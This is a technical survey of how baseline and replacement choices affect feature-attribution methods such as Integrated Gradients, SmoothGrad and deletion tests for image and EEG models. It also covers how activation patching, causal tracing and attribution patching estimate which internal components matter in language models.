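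Retraining the network can also make attributions more stable. Yeh and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images altered to mislead it, which tends to flatten sharp changes in the gradient. For the gradient multiplied by the distance, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36, without any smoothing of the map. These improvements are much larger than those from averaging on the ordinary network, but retraining doesn't help explain a prediction that the ordinary network has already made.

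## Gaussian baselines compared with fixed baselines

Many users of Integrated Gradients choose a black image, an average colour or a blurred copy of the input as the baseline. Comparing these with a Gaussian baseline requires knowing which kind a study used, because some programs add Gaussian noise to the input and others use an image of pure noise, independent of the input.

For a linear model, noise centred on the input gives scores that average to zero, while pure noise with mean zero gives the same average scores as a black baseline. Pure noise helps explain why the network responds more to an image than to a meaningless one, and centred noise helps explain how the output changes when noise corrupts the image.

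### What each baseline treats as missing

A baseline is supposed to represent missing information, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several ways of doing so. The simplest is a fixed value, usually zero, but a fixed value can be meaningful itself. In the article's medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A zero baseline gives a blood sugar reading of zero no attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

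The alternatives have other weaknesses:

| Baseline | What it removes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | Everything that differs from that colour | Parts of the object in that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Each pixel's value, by moving it as far as the valid range allows | The result still carries much information about the image |
| Blurred input | Fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low |
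| Uniform noise | Each pixel's value | A pixel can match its baseline by chance |
| Gaussian noise centred on the input | Each pixel's exact value | Chance matches, and at small $\sigma$ most of the image remains |
| Training images | This image, but not what images generally look like | The average needs many samples to settle |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that independent noise also breaks this correlation, which may be why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth.

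That explanation fits large noise better than small noise. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. Without clipping, adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ lowers the correlation to 0.82, while $\sigma = 1$ lowers it to 0.06.

### The first ablation tests

Sturmfels and colleagues compared maps by eye and found that the training-data, Gaussian and blurred baselines all gave reasonable results. They also showed why such judgements are risky. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer, and trained a network that reached over 99 per cent accuracy. Expected Gradients correctly highlighted the corner, which the network relied on heavily, whereas an edge detector drew a convincing outline of each digit.

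A less subjective comparison used 1,000 photographs that an Inception V4 network had classified correctly. The pixels were ranked by attribution, the highest-ranked ones were replaced with either the mean value or a blurred version, and the output for the correct class was recorded. Each method used 500 samples, and the Gaussian baseline was centred on the input with $\sigma = 1$.

Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring. In a second test, which replaced a box around the centre of mass of each map, all the baselines did about the same, only slightly better than a map of random noise. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so even a random map has its centre of mass near the object.

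These results provide little evidence about a Gaussian baseline with small noise. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ leaves little of the photograph. It takes a mid-grey pixel outside the valid range in 62 per cent of draws if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in 32 per cent if they run from −1 to 1. Sturmfels and colleagues call their choice of $\sigma$ somewhat arbitrary and recommend testing many values.

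Because the blurred baseline did well on the test that blurs pixels, Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether a uniform-noise baseline would do better on a test that replaces pixels with uniform noise. They left that experiment to others.

### Twelve baselines on two networks

A larger comparison comes from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input in $K$ steps, as Integrated Gradients does, but shares out the output change at each step differently. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after step $k$ and $g_i$ for the partial derivative there, the score is

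$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\,\Big(f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\Big).$$

The weights at each step add up to 1, so the scores satisfy completeness. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour pixels with steep slopes. Myana and colleagues use $\tau = 3$ and normally start from a black image.

They repeated their tests with twelve baselines on a transformer (EVA-02) and a convolutional network with ReLUs (ResNet101). They describe the Gaussian baseline as "standard normal noise", which suggests that it is pure noise, independent of the input. The table gives five of the twelve baselines.

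| Network and baseline | Insertion | Deletion | Overlap with object | Relative instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, zero | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.132 | 1.60 |
| EVA-02, channel mean | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.123 | 1.41 |
| EVA-02, blur | 0.580 | 0.564 | 0.097 | 1.44 |
| EVA-02, uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.091 | 1.45 |
| EVA-02, Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.558 | 0.032 | 1.41 |
| ResNet101, zero | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 1.07 |
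| ResNet101, channel mean | 0.490 | 0.328 | 0.156 | 2.74 |
| ResNet101, blur | 0.478 | 0.337 | 0.154 | 2.64 |
| ResNet101, uniform noise | 0.455 | 0.329 | 0.166 | 2.05 |
| ResNet101, Gaussian noise | 0.457 | 0.330 | 0.158 | 2.04 |

The insertion test reveals pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the network becomes confident, so a higher score is better. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better. Overlap compares the highlighted area with a hand-labelled outline of the object. Relative instability is the largest ratio of proportional change in the map to proportional change in the input, over 50 random neighbours that differ by at most 0.1 in each pixel.

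Replacing the zero baseline with Gaussian noise improves the insertion score by about 3 per cent on EVA-02 and worsens it by about 7 per cent on ResNet101. The deletion score gets slightly worse on both. Instability falls a little on EVA-02 and nearly doubles on ResNet101. Myana and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on the network, and that only the constant baselines behave consistently, since their insertion and deletion scores stay close to those for zero. However, a randomly chosen constant colour raised the relative instability on ResNet101 to about 90, though it had no such effect on EVA-02.

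The most striking change is on EVA-02, where overlap falls by three quarters with Gaussian noise. The drop probably comes from how the test handles extreme scores, rather than from highlighted pixels moving off the object. The test rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and counts the pixels above a series of thresholds. If a few pixels have extreme scores, nearly all the others fall below the thresholds and the highlighted area almost disappears. The share of pixels labeled correctly falls only from 0.705 to 0.697, which supports this explanation. Another method in the paper has an overlap of just 0.007 on the same network but still labels 0.695 of the pixels correctly, mostly by labeling everything as background.

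### Why the results for ERIG may not carry over

ERIG does not multiply by the distance $x_i - b_i$, so a black pixel can receive a nonzero score with a black baseline. In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so the baseline affects only the total that ERIG distributes among the pixels. All baselines whose output is below the input's therefore give the same ranking. Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels of the same model by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, and this ranking can change completely with the baseline. The small differences between constant baselines in ERIG are therefore not evidence that baseline colour matters little for Integrated Gradients.

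ERIG's stability also needs careful interpretation. With $\tau = 3$, a pixel with a slope of 0.1 gets only 0.3 per cent more weight than a pixel with no slope. Unless the slopes are much larger, every pixel gets almost the same score, and the ranking depends on small differences.

The reported noise levels suggest that this happens in practice. For ResNet101 with a black baseline, the estimated pixel-to-pixel noise in the map has a standard deviation of about $4\times10^{-9}$. If the output rises by 1 along the path, the average pixel in a 224×224 image scores about $2\times10^{-5}$, roughly 5,000 times that standard deviation. A nearly uniform map changes mainly when the total output difference changes, so its relative instability is a poor measure of whether the ranking of the pixels is stable. The differences between baselines in the last column may therefore largely reflect how the model's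 output at each baseline compares with its output at the input.

Using the same baseline for every attribution method can handicap one method more than another. Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons hold because every method used the same black baseline, but they varied the baseline only for ERIG. In Goh and colleagues' experiment, Integrated Gradients did better with a uniform noise baseline than with a zero baseline, so a black baseline may understate how well Integrated Gradients can do against ERIG.

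### Zero and Gaussian noise in brain recordings

Outside image classification, zero may already be the average value of the data. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explain a network that detects depression from electroencephalograms, which are recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. They divided recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people into two-second segments, each with 19 channels of 400 values. Before training, they subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, computing both from the training data only.

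After this step, a zero baseline is a flat line at the channel's average, so it is closer to the mean baseline in the image experiments than to a black image. Standard normal noise independent of the recording has the right average and overall size but the wrong mix of frequencies. The researchers took 200 measurements a second and filtered out activity above 40 cycles a second. Independent noise sampled at that rate spreads its power evenly up to 100 cycles a second, so 60 per cent of its power lies above 40, where the filter left very little in the recordings. The training data would have contained almost nothing like it. Adding the noise to the recording preserves the recording's own rhythms but introduces the same high frequencies.

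How a study summarises its scores can also hide the effect of the baseline. Šarčević and Frid averaged the absolute scores over time, then over people, to compare whole channels. In a linear model where a channel has weight $w$ and its normalised signal is roughly normal, the average absolute score is $0.80|w|$ from a zero baseline, $1.13|w|$ from one draw of independent standard normal noise, and $0.80|w|$ from one draw of the same noise centred on the input. All three rank the channels identically, although only the first two measure the recording's distance from a common reference.

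In the study, gradient-based and perturbation-based methods agreed substantially on which channels mattered, while DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based method, gave a different pattern. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the channels, but it does not show that the methods agree on individual moments in the recording, or on whether a moment pushed the prediction towards depression or away from it.

### A baseline on the decision boundary

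Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should be neutral for the network. They object to choosing one, such as a black image or noise, because it seems meaningless to people. They conclude that the baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output favors no class.

Informed Baseline Search, the method of Morasso and colleagues, samples points on the decision boundary and chooses one as the baseline for each input. For a two-class classifier that outputs a probability, the boundary is at 0.5, where the network favors neither class. If the input has a probability of 0.95, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to 0.45 and explain the rise from 0.5 to 0.95. Morasso and colleagues particularly want the signs of the scores to be reliable. For instance, if a larger hippocampus makes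 a healthy diagnosis more likely, the sign of its score should show that.

A Gaussian baseline centred on the input usually fails this requirement, because small noise leaves the predicted class unchanged. It would reach the decision boundary only if the input were already close to it or the noise were large. Pure Gaussian noise may not be neutral either, since a network can confidently classify a meaningless image.

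The proposal closely resembles the root method of Bach and colleagues and has the same problem that different points on the boundary can give different scores. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that baselines can produce very different attributions even when the network is neutral towards all of them, so neutrality alone is not enough to choose a baseline. Neutrality is also harder to define for a network with 1,000 classes, because at a point on the boundary between two classes, the network may still strongly rule out the other 998.

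Morasso and colleagues found little agreement about baselines in earlier work. Studies of brain scans and ImageNet photographs found that Gaussian noise and black baselines led to different attributions. Arras and colleagues got better results with the mean image as the baseline than with zero. Morasso and colleagues tested their own search on synthetic data, so its value for large image networks is still unproven.

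### How the replacement value can decide the winner

Most of these comparisons rely on deletion tests, which need their own baseline, the value that replaces each deleted pixel. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Baseline* that changing this value can change which attribution method scores best.

They define the deletion score as the sum of the network's outputs after replacing the top pixel, the top two, and so on up to all $d$ pixels. For a linear model, let $D_i$ be the average drop in the output when the test replaces pixel $i$. The first pixel replaced lowers the output in all $d$ steps, the second in $d-1$ steps, and the last in only one. If $u_k$ is the pixel in position $k$ of the ranking, the average score is

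$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,D_{u_k}.$$

The lowest possible score comes from replacing the pixels in decreasing order of $D_i$. If the replacement value is $r_i$, the drop is

$$D_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i]\big).$$

With zero as the replacement, this is $w_ix_i$, the Gradient×Input score. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, Occlusion-1 and RISE give the same ranking. Picard and colleagues prove that these four methods are optimal on this test.

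Changing the replacement can change the best ranking. Take $f = x_A + 3x_B$ at the input $(1, 0.4)$, where the output is 2.2:

| What the test does to a pixel | Average change from A | Average change from B | Best pixel to replace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with zero | −1.0 | −1.2 | B |
| Replaces it with standard normal noise | −1.0 | −1.2 | B |
| Replaces it with uniform noise from 0 to 1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | A |
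| Adds uniform noise from 0 to 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | A |
| Adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 | 0 | 0 | no difference |

The two Gaussian rows again differ in whether the noise is independent of the input or centred on it. Replacing pixels with standard normal noise gives the best score to the same ranking as replacing them with zero. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels makes every ranking score equally well on average, so a deletion test that does this could not identify the important pixels of a linear model.

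Picard and colleagues' second theorem covers a test that adds uniform noise. They conclude that Saliency, defined here as the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad are optimal because both rank the pixels by $w_i$. The proof has the sign reversed. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a pixel raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest score. In the example, starting with B, as Saliency does, gives a total of $3.7 + 4.2 = 7.9$, while starting with A gives $2.7 + 4.2 = 6.9$. The theorem would be correct for a test that subtracts the noise.

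The error does not affect the main point, since the best ranking still changes with the replacement. But the theorem describes adding noise to pixels, while the experiments replace pixels with noise. For replacement with uniform noise, the formula gives $w_i(x_i - ½)$, which is the mean Integrated Gradients score from a uniform-noise baseline and also the score from a mid-grey baseline. So in a linear model, a deletion test favours attribution methods whose baseline has the same average as the test's replacement value.

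### Deletion and insertion on real networks

Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried eleven replacements for the deleted pixels, including zero, average colours, shuffled pixels, and uniform and standard normal noise. All the noise was independent of the input. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one replacement to another, and the same happened with a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore make a preferred method look better, even unintentionally, by choosing a suitable replacement.

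The insertion test gave steadier rankings on the ResNet50, but because it relies on images unlike those the network saw in training. It starts from an image made entirely of the replacement value. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each image was by the distance from its internal features to those of the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, so the test may favour whichever method makes the image look normal soonest. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score came from images that were still fairly normal.

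This affects how to interpret the ERIG results for EVA-02, where Gaussian noise improved the insertion score but worsened the deletion score. The improvement is on the less trustworthy of the two tests, although the deletion result could also change with another replacement value. Subtracting one score from the other does not help. Picard and colleagues tested that combined measure with ten replacements and twelve attribution methods, and its rankings were also unstable.

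The goal is a replacement that removes information while keeping the image normal for the network. None of the existing replacements did both. The network confidently assigned a class to several images filled entirely with a common replacement value, so those images did not count as empty. Replacements that removed more information also made the images more unusual.

Filling a deleted region with a realistic patch from a generative model can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills in more snow. They conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image. By that standard, noise centred on the input is a poor replacement, because at small $\sigma$ it preserves nearly everything the network uses.

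To fix this, they build a separate replacement image for each network, chosen to bring the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constant terms determine the output. To keep the image natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the training data and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear. The resulting images removed information more efficiently than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data.

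This is a sensible convention, but the result still depends on the replacement. For a linear model, the best ranking is still $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $r$ is now the new image. Picard and colleagues show a better balance between removing information and keeping images normal, but not that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is the correct one. The search can also end at different images because the problem is not convex.

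### SmoothTaylor's perturbation test

SmoothTaylor's perturbation test replaces windows of pixels with uniform random values. This noise is independent of the input, unlike the noise in SmoothTaylor's scores. Since the test and the method both use noise, the test might favour SmoothTaylor.

In a linear model, the test should favour Integrated Gradients with uniform-noise baselines. If the random values average mid-grey, the best ranking orders windows by the sum of $w_i(x_i - ½)$ over each window, and Integrated Gradients with these baselines estimates exactly these scores. SmoothTaylor's scores in a linear model are only sampling error, which reflects the size of the slopes, not the distance from mid-grey. The test therefore gives SmoothTaylor no built-in advantage over Integrated Gradients with noise baselines, so its small lead over Integrated Gradients with 20 such baselines can't be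 attributed to one.

The larger lead over the zero baseline is harder to interpret. If zero meant black, the test put that version at a disadvantage, because Integrated Gradients measured each pixel's distance from black while the test moved pixels towards mid-grey. If zero referred to normalised pixels, it was close to the average colour of ImageNet photographs, which is near mid-grey, so the mismatch would be small and could not explain much of the gap.

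Goh and colleagues rank the windows by absolute score, which affects every method in their experiment. This ranking can put a window first even if it counts against the predicted class, in which case replacing it raises the output. Unusual images are less of a concern because the test replaces at most 30 windows, which cover 13 per cent of a 224×224 photograph.

Repeating the test with black, average-colour and blurred windows would show how much the result depends on the noise. If SmoothTaylor still led with all of them, the choice of replacement could not explain its lead.

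## Gaussian-corrupted baselines in language models

Researchers who study language models often want to score the model's internal parts instead of its inputs, and they too must choose where to take derivatives. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. A part's activations are the numbers it produces on a given text.

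To find out which activations matter, researchers compare two runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt that the model completes correctly, while the corrupted run lacks the information needed for the answer. These runs correspond respectively to the input and the baseline in earlier sections. Researchers can corrupt the prompt by adding Gaussian noise or by changing its words.

### Causal tracing

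Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should predict "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store all the activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again.
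3. Repeat the noisy run, but reset one activation to its stored clean value and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The noise has a standard deviation of $3\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. Meng and colleagues used ten draws for each prompt. Over 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly without noise, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent. Restoring the state of the subject's last token around layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points according to the main text, but the appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 per cent, which implies a gain of 6.5 points. Restoring ten neighbouring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts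 about the subject.

A noisy embedding is a Gaussian-perturbed baseline, but the noise is far larger than in the Taylor methods. SmoothTaylor worked best with noise of 0.3 to 0.7 on normalised pixels, and causal tracing uses roughly 4 to 10 times as much relative to the spread of the data. If clean embedding values have a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, noise makes up 90 per cent of the variance of the corrupted values, and their correlation with the clean ones is only 0.32.

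Causal tracing needs large noise because small noise barely changes the answer. With a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to show which activations closed it. Uniform noise between $-3\sigma_t$ and $3\sigma_t$ gave usable but smaller effects, as did Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings. A Taylor expansion is most accurate when the noise is small, but causal tracing can use large noise because it runs the model for every restoration instead of estimating the result from derivatives.

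Meng and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients for the same activations, but the resulting maps were scattered and did not highlight the subject's last token or the middle MLPs. They report using 50 integration steps but don't name a baseline, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether the noise or the exact restorations made causal tracing clearer.

### Gaussian noise or different words

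In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared Gaussian noise with token replacement, which replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They used the same noise level as causal tracing and restored clean activations under both kinds of corruption.

The first test used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from token replacement, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together.

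The second test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to a set of attention heads, called a circuit. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". Over 500 prompts, they counted a head as detected if its average effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected different sets of heads with the two corruptions under all three measures of the output. With noise, one head also appeared harmful under two of the measures, although on clean prompts it helps by signalling the repeated name.

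The attention patterns may explain why. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, while noise left attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the copying heads. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the model's preference for the right name reached 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Noise therefore appears to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the name.

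They recommend token replacement whenever possible, and noise when there are no similar words with the same number of tokens. They do not call the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

The factual test alone would be weak evidence against noise, because the two corruptions can remove different information. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so restoring an activation that carries only this information changes nothing. Noise can remove that information, in which case restoring the same activation helps. The attention results are harder to explain by this difference.

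### Two directions and two gradients

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run "denoising" and inserting a corrupted activation in the clean run "noising", even when no Gaussian noise is involved. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

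Noising applies Occlusion-1 to activations. Denoising does the reverse, starting from the corrupted run and restoring one activation at a time. For the book-and-desk function, $3x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, noising gives the desk a score of 2 and denoising gives it 0.

Patching every activation separately takes too many runs for a large model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. For an activation $a$ and a measure $M$ of the output, the estimated effect of restoring the clean value is

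$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted run}},$$

and the estimated effect of inserting the corrupted value is

$$(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{clean run}}.$$

The first formula expands at the baseline and the second at the input. Nanda's post *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique, uses the first. Nanda estimates that the technique makes scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply the second formula to the connections between parts, which they call edges. Kramár and colleagues also take the gradient in the clean run. All three use pairs of prompts instead of Gaussian noise.

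In the book-and-desk example, the gradients in the empty scene (3 and 0) and in the full scene (5 and 2) match the exact effects of patching in each direction. The choice of expansion point therefore depends first on which intervention's effect the researcher wants to estimate. The accuracy of that estimate depends separately on how much the output curves as the activation changes.

KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the clean ones, doesn't work when the gradient is taken in the clean run. It is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero, and the second formula gives every activation a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoid KL divergence for this reason. In the corrupted run the gradient is usually not zero, so KL divergence works with the first formula.

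### How well the estimates match exact patching

Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, and found a weak match ($R^2$ = 0.27). They took the best-fit slope of 0.531 to mean that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be, but this doesn't follow, because scatter alone flattens such a line. Together, the slope and the $R^2$ imply that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread. The estimates do overshoot for several outlying edges, though. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation for these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, they found a curve that bends away from the initial tangent.

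The method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower search based on exact patching, on two of three tasks. Finding a circuit depends more on ranking the edges well than on the sizes of their scores.

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two reasons a Taylor expansion can miss important activations. The first is saturation, which leaves an attention head with almost no gradient in the clean run. They reduce this problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the expansion only for the rest of the model. The second is cancellation between an activation's direct effect and its effect through later layers, where a small error in either can bring the estimated total close to zero.

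They also tried unrelated text as the corrupted prompt, and the estimates were only somewhat less effective. This suggests that the corruption doesn't need to be chosen carefully when the gradients come from the clean run, but unrelated text still has ordinary embeddings, unlike Gaussian noise. On the sentences about names, their improved method did notably worse when they judged it against denoising instead of noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. They don't make clear whether they also moved the gradient to the corrupted run. If they didn't, part of the gap would come from comparing estimates of one intervention with measurements of another.

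More recent work focuses on correcting the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces it to curvature along the patch direction and proposes a second-order correction, similar to the second-order attributions that Deng and colleagues tested on images.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80 per cent of the test error. The errors were similar on separate calibration and test data, so a few exact patches can correct much of the error. But estimates that match exact patching well on one model aren't guaranteed to match it on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. In one of them, π0.5, the estimates had no significant correlation with exact patching ($r = 0.089$). When the researchers changed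 directions in the instructions, the estimates predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but exact patching gave a negative effect.

### Averaging gradients between the two runs

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which combines Syed and colleagues' edge method with Integrated Gradients. It averages gradients over several points between the two runs, so a flat region at one end matters less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same idea to single components. If $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, the score is

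$$(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\,e_{\text{corr}} + \alpha_k(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})},$$

where the fractions $\alpha_k$ cover the range from 0 to 1.

This score does not estimate the effect of patching in either direction. In the book-and-desk example, the average gradients are 4 and 1, halfway between the exact effects of restoring and inserting. The clean-run gradient would give the exact effect of removing either object, so averaging makes the estimate of that effect worse. Averaging helps when the error from curvature in a single activation is larger than the difference between the two directions.

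*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default and credits it with completeness. Completeness holds when the activations being scored move in a straight line, but moving the embeddings in a straight line generally moves activations in deeper layers along a curve. Suppose an embedding $e$ moves from 0 to 1, an activation is $a = e^2$, and the output is $M = a^2$. Both $a$ and $M$ rise by 1, but the gradient of $M$ with respect to $a$ averages 2/3 over the embedding's path, so the score accounts for only two thirds of the change in output.

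The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) has four tasks and five models, and one of its two tracks compares methods for locating important components. The benchmark is useful for choosing a method, but the methods differ in several ways at once, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that a method's expansion point is better.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the edge methods need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. Such a prompt can be hard to find. Gaussian noise leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so it could supply the corrupted run when no matching prompt exists, but it risks the disruption that Zhang and Nanda observed.

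### Gaussian noise with gradients at the corrupted point

No published study appears to isolate the combination of Gaussian noise and gradients taken in the corrupted run. Meng et al. and Zhang and Nanda add Gaussian noise, but they measure the effect of restoring activations exactly instead of estimating it with gradients. Nanda takes gradients in the corrupted run, but corrupts the prompt by changing a word. A direct test would use both kinds of corruption, take gradients in both the clean and corrupted runs, and compare each estimate with exact patching in the same direction.

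For the subject's embeddings, the estimated effect of restoring one value is $-\varepsilon_i$ times the gradient at the noisy point. This is SmoothTaylor's score, so its average over many draws should reflect curvature instead of slope. Curvature may suit factual recall better than it suits images, because the probability of the right answer tends to fall whichever way the noise moves the subject's embeddings.

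A toy output of $e^{-\varepsilon^2/2}$, which peaks at the clean embedding, shows what the size of the noise does:

| Noise $\varepsilon$ | True gain from restoring | Estimate from the corrupted point | Estimate from the clean point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gradient at the clean point is zero because the output peaks there, so it gives an estimated gain of zero. The gradient at the corrupted point gives about twice the true gain for small noise but only a tenth of it for large noise, where the output is nearly flat again. Averaging the gradient along the whole line between the two points would give the exact gain in this one-variable case. Causal tracing needs large noise to produce a measurable effect, so a single gradient at the corrupted point may give a poor estimate.

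The match with SmoothTaylor holds only at the embeddings. In deeper layers, the difference between the clean and corrupted activations need not average to zero, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Part of the slope can then remain after averaging, even when the noise is centred on the clean embedding.
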